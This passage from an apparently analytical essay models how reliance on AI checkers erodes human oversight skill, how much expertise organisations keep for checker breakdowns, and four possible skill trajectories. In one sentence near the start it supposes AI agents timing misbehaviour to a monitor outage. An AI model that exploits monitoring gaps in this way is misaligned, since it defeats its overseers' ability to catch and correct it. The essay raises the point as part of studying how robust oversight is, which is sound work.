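| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 50.0% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 21.5% |

When a checker finds nearly everything, extra human skill catches very few additional errors until the checker breaks down. In this model, the organisation therefore chooses to let skill decline, even though it foresees the loss and bears all the harm from missed errors. Over the long run, including breakdowns, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During breakdowns, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the one with the weakest.

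Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what can go wrong during a breakdown. It is a bad one for a company whose AI agents could do serious damage in a week without a working monitor, especially if an agent could time its misbehavior to the outage.

Organisations that don't bear all the harm from missed errors keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the damage keeps expertise of 0.57, compared with 2.46 for one that bears all of it. When the checker fails, it catches 23% of errors instead of 50%. This case may be more realistic, since much of the harm from a missed error falls on patients or customers.

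In Gan and Gan's model, it is fairly cheap to maintain enough skill at all times to catch at least half of all errors without the checker. This requirement adds nothing to the total cost with the two weaker checkers, because the organisations already meet it, and about 15% with the best one. All these figures depend on the assumed costs and on a survival rate of 0.85, which Gan and Gan chose for illustration.

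Retraining people after the tool has failed is a poor substitute, because training takes time to work. Suppose that an organisation needs 1 unit of expertise, that it keeps a share q = 0.9 of its expertise each period, and that new training first helps four periods after the breakdown. If it starts with 1 unit, it will have 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training helps. To still have 1 unit after those three periods, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372.

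In the earlier example of reviewers, an organisation that must always catch at least 50% of errors would have to start by catching about 60%. If training took eight periods to help, the organisation would have to start with 2.09 times the required expertise. The true requirement may be lower, because people also practise when they check by hand during a breakdown.

Competition for staff could push employers the other way. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model a firm whose AI does a task better than its workers but sometimes fails. Involving a worker more closely in the task lowers output now but builds skill for later. If workers can't leave, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, who gain the most from it. If workers can leave, they prefer jobs that build their skills, so the firm may shift practice towards its more skilled workers to attract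 and keep them.

That would tend to widen the spread of skill, and even a modest widening can protect the number of highly skilled people. But the result applies only when the AI outperforms the workers and the firm can't just offer more money. AI companies compete on pay, so the model may fit them less well than it fits hospitals and insurers. Singh and colleagues also find that if workers care little about what a job will teach them, the risk of losing them makes a firm invest less in their skills, as economists have traditionally expected.

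Their model treats capability and reliability as separate kinds of progress in AI. When a system becomes more capable, meaning it does better work when it functions, a firm competing for staff has more reason to involve them, since they can learn more from a better system. When the system becomes more reliable, the firm has less need for a human fallback. People also learn most from a system that usually works but sometimes fails, so involvement can be highest at a middling level of reliability, and a tool that almost never fails may be the worst for keeping people in practice.

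Some employers have begun making sure that staff still practice working without AI. Singh and colleagues give the example of Shell, which requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. They also cite a Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they could already see deskilling, and more than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. Managers rarely test their staff without AI, so the survey is better evidence of how worried they are than of how much skill anyone has lost.

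### When reliance feeds on itself

The equation at the start of this section fixes the amount of practice in advance. But people may hand over more work as they see the AI outperform them, which leaves them less practised and makes the AI look better still. Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model this loop between skill and reliance in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. In their model, skill settles at a single level if reliance never changes, as in the simple equation, but when reliance responds to results, two people who start out almost alike can end up with very different levels of skill.

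A simplified version with assumed numbers, again with q at 0.9, shows how. Suppose that people with at least 70 units of skill trust themselves enough to keep practising fully, which adds 10 units a year, while people below 70 delegate most of their work and gain only 3. Someone who starts at 75 rises to 91 in ten years. Someone who starts at 65 falls to 42 in that time, and eventually to 30. Now suppose that a better AI system comes out and people need at least 80 units to feel that their own work is worth the trouble. Someone who starts at 75 will then delegate too, and fall to 46 in ten years.

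Huang and Vishnoi likewise find that more capable AI can widen the range of starting points that lead to low skill. They offer no data, but testers could check whether scores on an unaided test begin to split into a high group and a low group, with few people in between. A loop of this kind would be a good explanation for such a split, which might hardly change the average score at first.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic result, in which more AI assistance lowers the whole long-run distribution of skill. That result depends largely on the assumption that AI help replaces a person's own effort one for one. This may be true for someone who copies answers, but it is much less likely for someone who asks for a hint and then does the work.

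The most ambitious of these models covers thinking in general. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) follows two abilities, reasoning about unfamiliar problems and knowledge built up through experience. Each supports the other, and AI can strengthen or weaken either. In one set of scenarios, AI makes reasoning fade faster but helps people turn their reasoning into knowledge. The outcome depends on the strength of the harm (n) and the strength of the help (p), each measured relative to the normal strength of the process it affects. Both abilities end up lower when p is less than n, and higher when p is more than 1.89 times n. In between, knowledge rises and reasoning falls.

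| Help from AI (p), with harm (n) at 0.5 | Reasoning, IQ points | Knowledge, IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 0.70 | −2.1 | +3.4 |
| 1.20 | +2.3 | +12.2 |

In the middle row, reviewers would know more than their predecessors and do well on questions about their field, but they would be slightly worse at working out why an unfamiliar result was wrong. A test of knowledge alone would show progress and miss this decline.

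The model also has a point of no return. If AI weakens the way reasoning builds knowledge enough, abilities keep falling instead of settling at a lower level. Shortly before that point, people recover more slowly from temporary setbacks. When the remaining distance to it shrinks to a quarter of what it was, recovery takes about twice as long. Slow recovery could be a useful early warning, but Jolakoski and colleagues advise against relying on it yet because their model leaves out random fluctuations and differences between people.

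A stronger reason for caution is that Jolakoski and colleagues tried a range of values for AI's effects instead of estimating them from data. One combination also makes reasoning swing between about 9 and 43 IQ points over a 31.5-year cycle, far below anything seen in a healthy population. Equations that can produce decline, growth, collapse and a 30-year cycle are useful for working out what to look for, but not for predicting which of these will happen.

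### Four trajectories

The assumptions combine into four broad trajectories. The table covers the same reviewers, with a 5% false-alarm rate and errors that get no harder to find. Every number in the second column is an assumption, and q is 0.9 wherever practice changes.

| Trajectory | Assumption | Errors caught after 5 years | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Practice falls by 10% | 49% | 48% | 47% |
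| Slow generational decline | Veterans keep their skill, and newcomers are 0.5 SD less skilled | 49% | 48% | 45% |
| Fast loss in exposed professions | Practice falls by 80% | 40% | 33% | 26% |
| Improvement through good tutoring | Practice becomes 20% more effective | 52% | 54% | 55% |

**Stable.** Oversight skill could hold up because people still do most of their own checking, because reviewing AI work turns out to be good practice, or because the skill fades slowly. The evidence from calculators and from the Norwegian and Japanese colonoscopy studies fits this trajectory best. The earliest sign of it would be that heavy AI users check much less on their own than they used to but score as well as ever when tested without AI. Steady scores among people who barely use AI would be only weak evidence for it.

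In a **slow generational decline**, newcomers fail to form the skill. The experiments with students and with programmers learning a new library point towards this, at least in the short run. For the first ten years, the profession's average is almost the same as on the stable trajectory. But newcomers catch only 40% of errors from the start, so their first few rounds of test results would distinguish this decline from the stable trajectory.

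**Fast loss in exposed professions.** A fast loss requires both a large drop in practice and a skill that fades quickly. Programming is the obvious candidate, since AI already writes most of the new code at several large companies. The first sign would be a steep fall in recorded hours of unaided checking, followed by lower unaided scores among experienced people. Under these assumptions, d′ would be about 0.12 lower after two years and 0.17 lower after three. The yearly panel of 450 people per group could detect a fall of a little over 0.1, so it would probably detect the decline within three years and could confirm it a year later.

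If people practiced less but their scores didn't drop, that would count against this trajectory. It would also count against it if their scores dropped but recovered after a few weeks of working without AI, because such a quick recovery would mean they had probably lost the habit of checking rather than the ability.

AI could also improve oversight skill by giving reviewers better practice. An AI tutor could plant new errors in realistic reports every day, tell reviewers which ones they missed and give them more of the kinds they found hard to spot. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 analysis of medical training in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical teaching for specific skills.

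There is little evidence that AI can improve people's oversight skills. The guiding chatbot in Bastani and colleagues' school experiment avoided most of the harm to learning, but its users did no better in the final exam than students who had practised without AI. The first sign of improvement would come from a trial that randomly assigned some trainees to practise with an AI tutor that plants errors. Those trainees would later have to find more errors than the others without the tutor's help, including kinds of error it had never planted.

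Because AI use is so uneven across professions, the national average for oversight skill could stay flat for a decade while programmers lost skill quickly and some well-taught group of doctors improved. For the workforce as a whole, fast loss looks unlikely within ten years, because too few people have handed over most of their checking to AI. That could change quickly if agents spread from software to other office work.

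Daily results would not reliably show which trajectory a profession was on. If errors also became harder to find at the assumed 3% a year, reviewers on the stable trajectory would catch about 32% of them after ten years. Reviewers on the fast-loss trajectory would catch almost the same share if errors stayed equally hard to find, even though they would have lost half of their expertise and reviewers on the stable trajectory would have kept nearly all of their skill.
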